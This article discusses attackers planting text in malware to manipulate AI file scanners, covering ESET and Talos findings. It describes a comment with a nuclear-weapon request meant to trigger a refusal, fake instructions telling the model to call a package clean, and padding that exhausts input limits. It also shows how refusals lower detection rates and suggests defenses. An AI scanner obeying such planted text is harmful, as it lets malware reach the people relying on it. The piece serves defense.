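A language model that examines a file receives the analyst's instructions and the file's contents together, and may confuse the two. Attackers have begun to exploit this. ESET's *GuardBreaker*, published in September 2026, describes a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. The script included a request for help building a nuclear weapon, placed in a comment that had no effect when the script ran. The comment was apparently meant to make an AI scanner refuse to continue before it reached the malicious code, which downloaded further malware.

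ESET mentions similar attempts in which malicious software packages contained fake instructions to the model, including one to report the package as clean. Another package contained so much repeated text that a model might reach its input limit before the malicious code. These cases show that attackers expect AI scanners, but not that the tricks work.

In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026), of Cisco's security research group Talos, examined 84 malicious files that contained text aimed at AI analysis. The files came from four families and were collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The first family was a script that gave an attacker control of a computer. It included a comment telling AI models that the script was harmless and only generated prime numbers. Over the next 15 months, at least four other attackers copied the comment into nine scripts of their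 own.

The best of these techniques steered the analysis in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. They take almost no effort to add, so attackers may find them worthwhile even at a modest success rate. But the text can only influence the model if the model can read it, so a scanner can search for it. Fetterman recommends designing analysis systems to treat any text inside a file as evidence and never as an instruction.

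### Why a refusal is not a clean verdict

An AI scanner can fail to give a verdict on a file. If the product blocks only files that the model classifies as malicious, it lets that file through, just as it would a file classified as clean. An attacker can then get malware past the product by stopping the analysis, without having to make the malware look harmless.

Suppose a model catches 96% of the malicious scripts it analyses, and planted text makes it refuse to analyse 300 out of 1,000. It catches 672 of the remaining 700. If the product lets the refused scripts run, its TPR falls from 96% to 67%. If it holds them and sends them to another layer that catches 80% of them, that layer stops 240 more and the TPR is 91%.

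A refusal can be a sign of malware. In the test of Gemini on 1,000 sandbox reports, the model returned an error on three, apparently because its safeguards classed the contents as prohibited. All three reports were about malware, so counting these errors as detections would have raised the TPR from 96.2% to 96.8% without adding false alarms. But three reports are very few, and although the model refused none of the 500 reports on harmless programs, its true refusal rate for such programs could still be about 0.6%.

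Blocking every refused file automatically would create a different weakness. Somebody could plant the same kind of text in harmless software to get it blocked, and a security company's own training material might contain such text for good reasons. It is safer to hold the file until a sandbox, another model or a person has examined it. In *Sorry, I can't help with that*, Bianco (2026), also from Talos, argues that defenders need to be able to customise the safeguards of the models they use, which could reduce refusals.

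The same applies to an analysis that crashes, runs out of time or covers only part of a file. If a model reads the first half of a script and finds nothing wrong, the second half still needs to be checked.
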